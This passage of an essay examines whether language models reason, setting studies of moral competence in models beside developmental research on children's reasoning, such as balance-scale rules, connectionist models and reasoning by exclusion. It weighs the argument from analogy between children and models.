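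Probe accuracy can also miss differences between models. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. The probe's best accuracy was 74% or 75% in every case. It took less random noise to make the probe fail on the model trained on moral statements than on the one trained on fables, but this difference was barely statistically significant after he corrected for the overall size of the activity. This is weak evidence that a model represents the distinction less robustly when trained on repeated rules than on stories.

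### Moral competence and moral verdicts

Several recent studies try to test the reasons behind moral verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. It cites Haas and colleagues for the "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

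Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five skills: identifying morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. They object that most tests present scenarios with the relevant features already highlighted. Such a test is like testing modus ponens only with sentences that contain "if", because the model can tell from the wording which standard applies.

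*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 models with stages of human moral development. Nearly all the explanations used the language of the highest stages, whatever the model's size or the prompt, and some models' justifications did not match the actions they chose. The paper suggests that fine-tuning had taught the models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it, though it acknowledges that its evidence is only correlational. Consistent high-stage language does not establish this on its own, since a competent adult would also use it, so the mismatch between justifications and actions is stronger evidence.

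*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that several studies have understated what models can do. In its tests, frontier models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of cases, and their schemes captured 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that the models can identify what matters, but it doesn't show whether those considerations determine their choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it, however well they analyse a case.

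The mismatch between reasons and choices is easier to test than concern for others. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded language favours one action and sound reasoning favours another. A model that has learned only the rhetoric should make systematic errors on these pairs, but a model whose choices depend on its reasons should not.

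## Children's reasoning and what the comparison shows

Childhood is a second case in which reasoning competence develops over time, since every adult who reasons well was once an infant who could not follow an argument. Psychologists disagree about whether children advance in stages or gradually, and about whether rules produce children's answers. Their findings also matter for an argument from analogy, which holds that if children become reasoners through gradual training, and language models develop in similar ways, then perhaps models become reasoners too.

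### Four rules for a balance scale

Jean Piaget, who gave the best-known account of stages, held that children from about 7 can reason logically about objects in front of them, and that from about 11 or 12 they can also reason about hypothetical situations and deal with several factors systematically. He thought a new stage reorganised the child's thinking as a whole, so on his account reasoning develops through broad shifts rather than gradually.

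In one task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget described in 1958, a child predicts whether a balance scale will tip left, tip right or stay level when a pin holding the beam is removed. Identical weights sit on pegs at different distances from the pivot. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot and compare the results, called torques. Three weights at distance 2 have a torque of 6, and two weights at distance 4 have a torque of 8, so the side with fewer weights goes down.

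In 1976 Robert Siegler replaced Piaget's interviews with sets of problems on which different methods lead to different errors. He described four rules:

- Rule I compares only the number of weights.
- Rule II also compares distances, but only when the numbers of weights are equal.
- Rule III always considers both, but guesses when they point to opposite sides.
- Rule IV compares torques.

Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, list the scores to expect from each rule. Here are four kinds of problem, written as weights × distance:

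| Left side and right side | Side that goes down | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 and 2 × 2 | Left | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 2 and 3 × 4 | Right | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 × 2 and 2 × 3 | Left | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 × 2 and 2 × 4 | Right | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III understands more about balance but scores lower overall, about 67% instead of 75% on an equal mixture of these problems. On problems like four weights at distance 2 against two weights at distance 3, the child's score falls from 100% to 33% and later returns to 100%.

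Psychologists call this a U-shaped curve. In the most famous example, many children first say "went", then switch to "goed" because they have learned the regular past-tense ending and apply it too widely, and later return to "went". In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland built a network whose accuracy on irregular verbs dipped in a similar way. Pinker and Prince objected that the dip came when the researchers abruptly expanded the training set from ten common verbs, mostly irregular, to 420 verbs, mostly regular. A U-shaped curve can therefore come from a change in the learner or in what it is taught. Either way, a learner can get worse at one kind of problem while making progress, as Saxe and colleagues' network did when it briefly predicted that salmon can fly.

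Siegler later gave up the idea that one rule replaces another. When he followed children closely over many problems, he found that the same child used several methods. A five-year-old adding 3 and 5 may count up from one, count on from the larger number, or remember the answer. According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, Siegler thinks the familiar staircase of stages is a statistical illusion, because researchers looking for the typical thinking of each age remove this variety from their data. Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model*, a textbook figure, shows his alternative, in which children increasingly rely on advanced strategies as they get older and sometimes discover new ones.

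The share of problems on which a child uses a better method may grow gradually, but the change on any single problem is abrupt because the child either uses the method or doesn't.

### A network that learns to balance

In 1989 James McClelland trained a small network on balance-scale problems. Its 20 input units represented one to five weights on each side, at distances from one to five. These connected to four middle units, two for weight and two for distance, which connected to two output units, one for each side. An output above 2/3 for the left side counted as the answer "left", one below 1/3 as "right", and anything between as "balance".

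The connections start with random strengths, and training adjusts them slightly after every problem. Nobody gives the network a rule, but it first ignores distance, like a child using Rule I, and later takes distance into account when the weights are equal, like a child using Rule II. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) trained ten such networks and tested them after each of many rounds of training. Most test scores were close to what Rule I or Rule II predicts, with fewer in between.

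Part of the explanation is that stacked layers learn slowly at first and faster in the middle, as the Saxe equation predicts. The scoring adds to the effect. Suppose the weights on the two sides are equal, but those on the left are farther from the fulcrum. As the network becomes more sensitive to distance, its left output might rise from 0.50 to 0.62 and then to 0.68. The first two outputs count as "balance" and the third counts as "left", so a small internal change turns a wrong answer into a right one.

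The network learned about weight first partly because of how McClelland designed its training. Each round included all 625 possible problems, plus nine extra copies of every problem in which the distances were equal. Only weight matters in those problems, and they made up 1,250 of the 1,750 in each round. Schapiro and McClelland say it is unclear whether children attend to weight first because they have had more experience with it. Distance may be harder to judge, since it depends on where the pivot is as well as where the weights are. The network therefore shows that gradual learning can produce stage-like behaviour, but it does little to explain why children's stages come in the order they do.

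Critics doubted that the resemblance was more than superficial. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated the simulation and looked for signs of sudden transitions drawn from catastrophe theory, which describes how a small, continuous change in a cause can produce a jump in its effect. They found none and concluded that such networks learn links between stimuli and responses rather than rules.

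In 2001 Jansen and van der Maas looked for the same signs in 314 children aged 6 to 10. The children answered nine problems with equal weights, in which the difference in distance grew from 1 to 5 and then shrank back to 1. A child who suddenly realised that distance matters should start answering correctly and continue to the end. A child showing hysteresis, the tendency to stay in a state once entered, might begin to succeed at a difference of 4 and not fail again until the difference had shrunk to 1. A child with only a graded sensitivity to distance should succeed on large differences and fail on small ones, whether the differences are growing or shrinking.

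McClelland's network could show only the graded pattern, because the researchers froze its connections during testing. Schapiro and McClelland therefore added random noise and a way to shift attention during the test. If the outputs favoured "left", for example, the network adjusted how much it attended to weight and to distance to make that answer more definite. It received no feedback on whether the answer was correct.

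| Pattern over the nine problems | Children | Extended network |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to succeed and continues to the end | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Succeeds only on the larger differences | 3.5% | 5.5% |

Most of the others either ignored distance throughout or used it throughout. Jansen and van der Maas had regarded hysteresis as sufficient evidence of discontinuous change, but the extended network produced about as much hysteresis through small adjustments.

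Schapiro and McClelland argue that most children also change gradually. The children took a short test before and after the series. Rule I predicts a score of 1 on this test, and Rule II predicts a score of 4. Of the children who started at 1 and improved, 57% finished at 2 or 3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a child who switches between two complete rules can also score 2 or 3, as Siegler's later theory would predict. Without an added assumption, a theory of separate rules has more difficulty explaining why a larger difference in distance should help.

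The network also matches the children only partly. Almost 7% of the children went straight from a score of 1 to 4, compared with 0.4% of the network's test sessions. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may change abruptly, perhaps because they form explicit rules.

Quinlan et al. (2007) raised a different difficulty in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*. Their networks, which added units as they learned, never mastered torque and sometimes acquired rules that nobody had seen before. Schapiro and McClelland's answer about torque is that only a minority of adolescents and adults use Rule IV, and those who do may be multiplying explicitly, which their network was never meant to model. The unfamiliar rules are a bigger problem for the comparison, because a network could match children on the usual problems and still learn something that no child learns.

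### Different tests, different development

Hofman and colleagues compared two large sets of children's answers. One came from 779 children and teenagers who took a paper test. The other came from 808 mostly younger children who played an online game with a time limit, immediate feedback and rewards.

They used a formula to describe children who combine weight and distance instead of applying separate rules:

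θ = α × Δw + (1 − α) × Δd

Δw and Δd are the differences in weight and distance between the right and left sides, and α is how much the child relies on weight. A positive θ favours "right" and a negative θ "left", but the child answers "balance" if θ is close enough to zero. For 3 × 2 and 2 × 4, Δw is −1 and Δd is 2. A child with α = 0.8 has a θ of −0.4 and wrongly favours the left, while one with α = 0.6 has a θ of 0.2 and rightly favours the right. So α could fall smoothly as a child grew up, and the child's answer would change as α passed 2/3.

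On the paper test, 36% of the children relied only on weight (α = 1), compared with about 4% in the online game. Most children who took the paper test fitted one of the known rules, but none of the four groups of children in the game data matched a known rule well. Children playing the game also did better when the torques differed more. A statistical model of separate rules fitted the paper test data best, while a model that combined separate groups with graded effects fitted the game data best.

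Hofman and colleagues think the demands of the task affect how children reason. The two groups also differed in age and practice, so the study can't establish which difference mattered. But stage-like results on the paper test did not guarantee stage-like results elsewhere. Jansen and van der Maas had already moved towards a mixed view after testing 905 people aged 5 to 19. *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002) reports both consistent and inconsistent use of rules, and proposes a model in which some transitions are sudden and others gradual.

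### Reasoning by exclusion

The balance scale task tests knowledge of physics as well as reasoning. Reasoning by exclusion needs less knowledge. For example, a child who knows that a toy is in A or B, and learns that it isn't in A, can conclude that it is in B.

When an experimenter hides a toy in one of two cups and shows that one is empty, children under two will search the other, but they may only be avoiding the empty cup. In 2016 Mody and Carey tested for this by hiding one sticker in each of two pairs of cups. They showed the child that one cup was empty, then let the child choose from all four. The empty cup's partner must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance. A child who just avoided the empty cup would choose its partner a third of the time. Children aged 3 to 5 chose it more often than that, but children aged two and a half did not.

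Although this looks like a new ability arriving at around three, the study can't show whether any one child changed suddenly, because it compared different children at different ages. The youngest children may also have struggled to keep track of two hidden stickers, an auxiliary factor rather than a lack of logic.

Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues reported in 2018 that much younger infants seem to reason by exclusion. They showed 12- and 19-month-olds animations in which two objects with identical tops went behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one object with only its top showing, so the infants could not tell which it was. When the other object came out from behind the screen, they had enough information to work out what was in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong object. Their pupils also widened more when the inference became possible than in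 scenes that required no inference.

If infants do represent "A or B" and "not A", they have some logical resources before they can talk and later get better at using them. But they may look longer simply because they keep track of two objects and update where each one is, which they could do without representing "or" or "not". In that case, success on the film would not show that one-year-olds have the rule that three-year-olds apply to cups, though tracking objects may be a basis for developing it.

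### School and the white bears

In the early 1930s Alexander Luria questioned villagers in Soviet Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many villagers without schooling declined to answer, explaining that they had never been there and could speak only about bears they had seen. People with even a little schooling usually said "white". Luria took this as evidence that social change had transformed how people think.

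Sylvia Scribner's later work, including studies of Kpelle farmers in Liberia, supports a different reading. Overall, unschooled people did little better than chance on such problems, while people with a few years of school did much better. But when unschooled people justified an answer by the premises rather than by their own experience, the answer was almost always right. Evidently they could draw the inference once they took the question to be about what follows from the premises. Schooling seems to have helped at least partly by teaching people to accept that kind of question.

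In 1988 Dias and Harris told four- to six-year-olds things such as "All cats bark. Rex is a cat", and asked whether Rex barks. The children reasoned from the false premise much more often when the experimenters presented it as make-believe. This suggests that children are able to draw the conclusion before they are willing to set experience aside.

These results suggest that logical reasoning develops gradually rather than in a single stage. A child may draw an inference in play years before drawing it in a test, and an adult may draw it about a familiar village but not about an unfamiliar place such as Novaya Zemlya. People with a partial grasp of an inference come to use it more widely by learning which situations call for it.

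### The argument from analogy

The comparison between children and models can support an argument like this:

1. Children become reasoners gradually, through training.
2. Language models show similar learning curves, orders of learning or errors.
3. So models become reasoners in the same way.

The first premise is true only with qualifications. Siegler's overlapping strategies and the research on schooling support gradual change, but some children jump straight from one balance rule to another. It is also doubtful that the change comes through training if infants start with logical resources. Children's experience would then develop an ability that evolution had partly provided, whereas a language model starts from random weights.

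Children also learn from far less language. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Liu and colleagues studied checkpoints trained on up to a trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as much. Children make up for this with other kinds of experience. They can move a weight along a beam to see what happens, and parents and teachers answer their questions and correct their mistakes.

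Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, suggests why text could partly replace such experience. Language leaves out most details of a situation and keeps those that people care about. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, as much as half a minute of poor-quality video. Rothschild argues that this compression makes general reasoning computationally manageable, and that the only AI systems to have shown such reasoning were trained extensively on language. He leaves open how far language shapes human reasoning. If the one-year-olds in the animation study were reasoning by exclusion, some human inference starts with very little language, which is another difference from language models.

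The second premise has some support. One model learned mathematical skills in an order similar to that of a school curriculum, and McClelland's network went through stages like those of children. Similar order is weak evidence, however, because it may come from the problems themselves. A learner who has mastered Rule IV always compares torques correctly, and so will also answer the equal-weight problems correctly. Two learners with nothing else in common could therefore both go from easy problems to hard ones.

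Shared errors are more informative than shared correct answers, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. But the modellers designed McClelland's network to neglect distance at first, and the past-tense network's U-shaped curve also depended on how it was trained. A better test would compare errors that the training was not designed to produce.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared people with language models not designed for the task. In an earlier experiment, people had seen sets of shapes and had to work out what a made-up word such as "wudsy" meant, which might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". Across four experiments, language models matched the human responses at least as well as the best existing models, which start with logical concepts such as "and" and "not" and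 use Bayesian methods to find a rule. The comparison tested how people and models learn a new rule within a task, not how they first acquired logical concepts.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If models became reasoners in the way children do, we would expect similar curves, but inferring a shared process from the curves alone would be affirming the consequent. Similar curves can still be evidence of a shared process, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely they would be without one. If they had a 90% chance of appearing when the processes are the same and a 60% chance when they differ, then by Bayes' theorem, finding them would raise the probability of a shared process from 50% to only 60%.

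Models of the balance scale task show that different mechanisms can produce similar results. In a model by Van Rijn and colleagues, a learner retrieves the idea that distance matters only if that idea's activation passes a threshold. This model can produce the same sudden, delayed and graded patterns as Schapiro and McClelland's network, in which attention to distance always varies by degree. Schapiro and McClelland point out that nobody had tested whether Van Rijn and colleagues' model also matches how often each pattern occurs. Loo and colleagues likewise found that the language models fit the human data about as well as the Bayesian models but made different predictions about which rules people infer. They conclude that the language models probably reach their answers in a different way.

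### Imperfect logic in people and models

Someone might reject the analogy because language models make errors that no logical system should make. Their reasoning depends on content, for example, although the validity of an argument depends only on its form. But people make the same kind of error. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard asked students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from the premises. The shares who said yes were roughly:

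| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

The students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. But they were also sensitive to logic, accepting more valid than invalid arguments for both kinds of conclusion. These results are equally hard to explain if the students had no logical competence or if logic alone determined their answers.

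In work first released in 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues found similar content effects in language models. Natarajan (2024), in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, describes their three tasks, which included judging whether syllogisms were valid. The models did best with realistic content, such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas". They did worst when the content contradicted common beliefs, such as puddles being bigger than seas, and their performance on nonsense words was in between. Models have improved greatly since then, but *MemoReason* (2026) found that newer ones still lost some accuracy when fictitious facts replaced familiar ones.

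If content effects alone disqualified language models as reasoners, they would disqualify people too. But these effects also don't show that models reason as people do. Loo and colleagues note that psychologists still disagree about why people make these errors. Some think ordinary reasoning never separates form from content, and others think people have logical competence but misread the question or run short of attention. Either explanation could also apply to a model.

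Natarajan argues that content effects in models reveal only their training data. He or she relies on three conditions for following a rule that Diane Proudfoot drew from Wittgenstein: a social environment, a history of training with correction, and treating some answers as correct and others as incorrect. Natarajan thinks models meet the first two but not the last, and illustrates this with an imaginary model trained on medieval text. The model would find arguments about a flat Earth easier than arguments about a round one. If Galileo showed it his evidence, it would not give up its old beliefs, and if he edited one belief directly, it would not revise the others that depend on it.

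The last point rests on Hase and colleagues' editing experiment, which doesn't show how larger models respond to evidence in a prompt. A medieval scholar brought up on the same books would also have found the familiar arguments easier. A norm of validity requires a reasoner to ignore whether a conclusion is believable, so a content effect is a lapse from that norm. Such a lapse would be odd evidence for treating the norm as binding, but its origin in the training data is no evidence that the model lacks the norm.

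### Fair tests on both sides

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines. Auxiliary factors can hide competence in either, so Firestone recommended putting similar constraints on both.

Earlier researchers had found that people handled certain deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. Andrew Lampinen reported in 2022 that a large model did better than those people had when he gave it a short prompt with some examples.

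The balance scale research also tested children and networks under unequal conditions. Children could learn and shift their attention during the test, while McClelland's original network could not change. The sudden patterns that critics had found missing from the network appeared once Schapiro and McClelland allowed it to change. But they did this by adding a mechanism rather than only changing the test conditions, so the result shows that a gradual learner could produce these patterns, not that the original network could.

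A fair comparison also requires caution about a model's successes. Unlike a three-year-old who chooses the right cup, a language model may have read thousands of descriptions of the experiment, so a tester should alter the problem before comparing the two. Researchers who blame a model's errors on an auxiliary factor should also show that removing it improves the model's performance, as developmental psychologists must when they credit a two-year-old with an ability that the child didn't show.

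### What a gradual origin allows

The comparison with children better supports a more modest argument, which answers a common objection to the idea that models could reason at all. The objection is that training only makes small adjustments to a network's weights, and no single adjustment gives the network any grasp of what follows from what, so the finished network can't have any either.

Learning to reason gradually doesn't rule out being able to reason, since adults can reason and they acquired the ability gradually. No single change in a child's brain, and no single lesson, turns a child who can't assess arguments into one who can. Even McDowell, who denies that natural laws can explain reasons, says that children come to respond to reasons gradually through their upbringing.

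This argument doesn't require children and models to learn in the same way, so the differences in their data, bodies and teachers don't affect it. It would also hold if infants turned out to have innate logical resources, because those resources would have come from evolution, which also proceeds by changes that involve no grasp of logic.

A critic can still argue that children have something models lack, such as a body, a starting stock of concepts, or a place in a community that holds them to what they say. But that would be a separate objection, and the critic would have to explain why reasoning requires the missing feature. A defender of models also has to show more than a gradual origin, because many things that form gradually, such as pebbles shaped by a river, can't reason.
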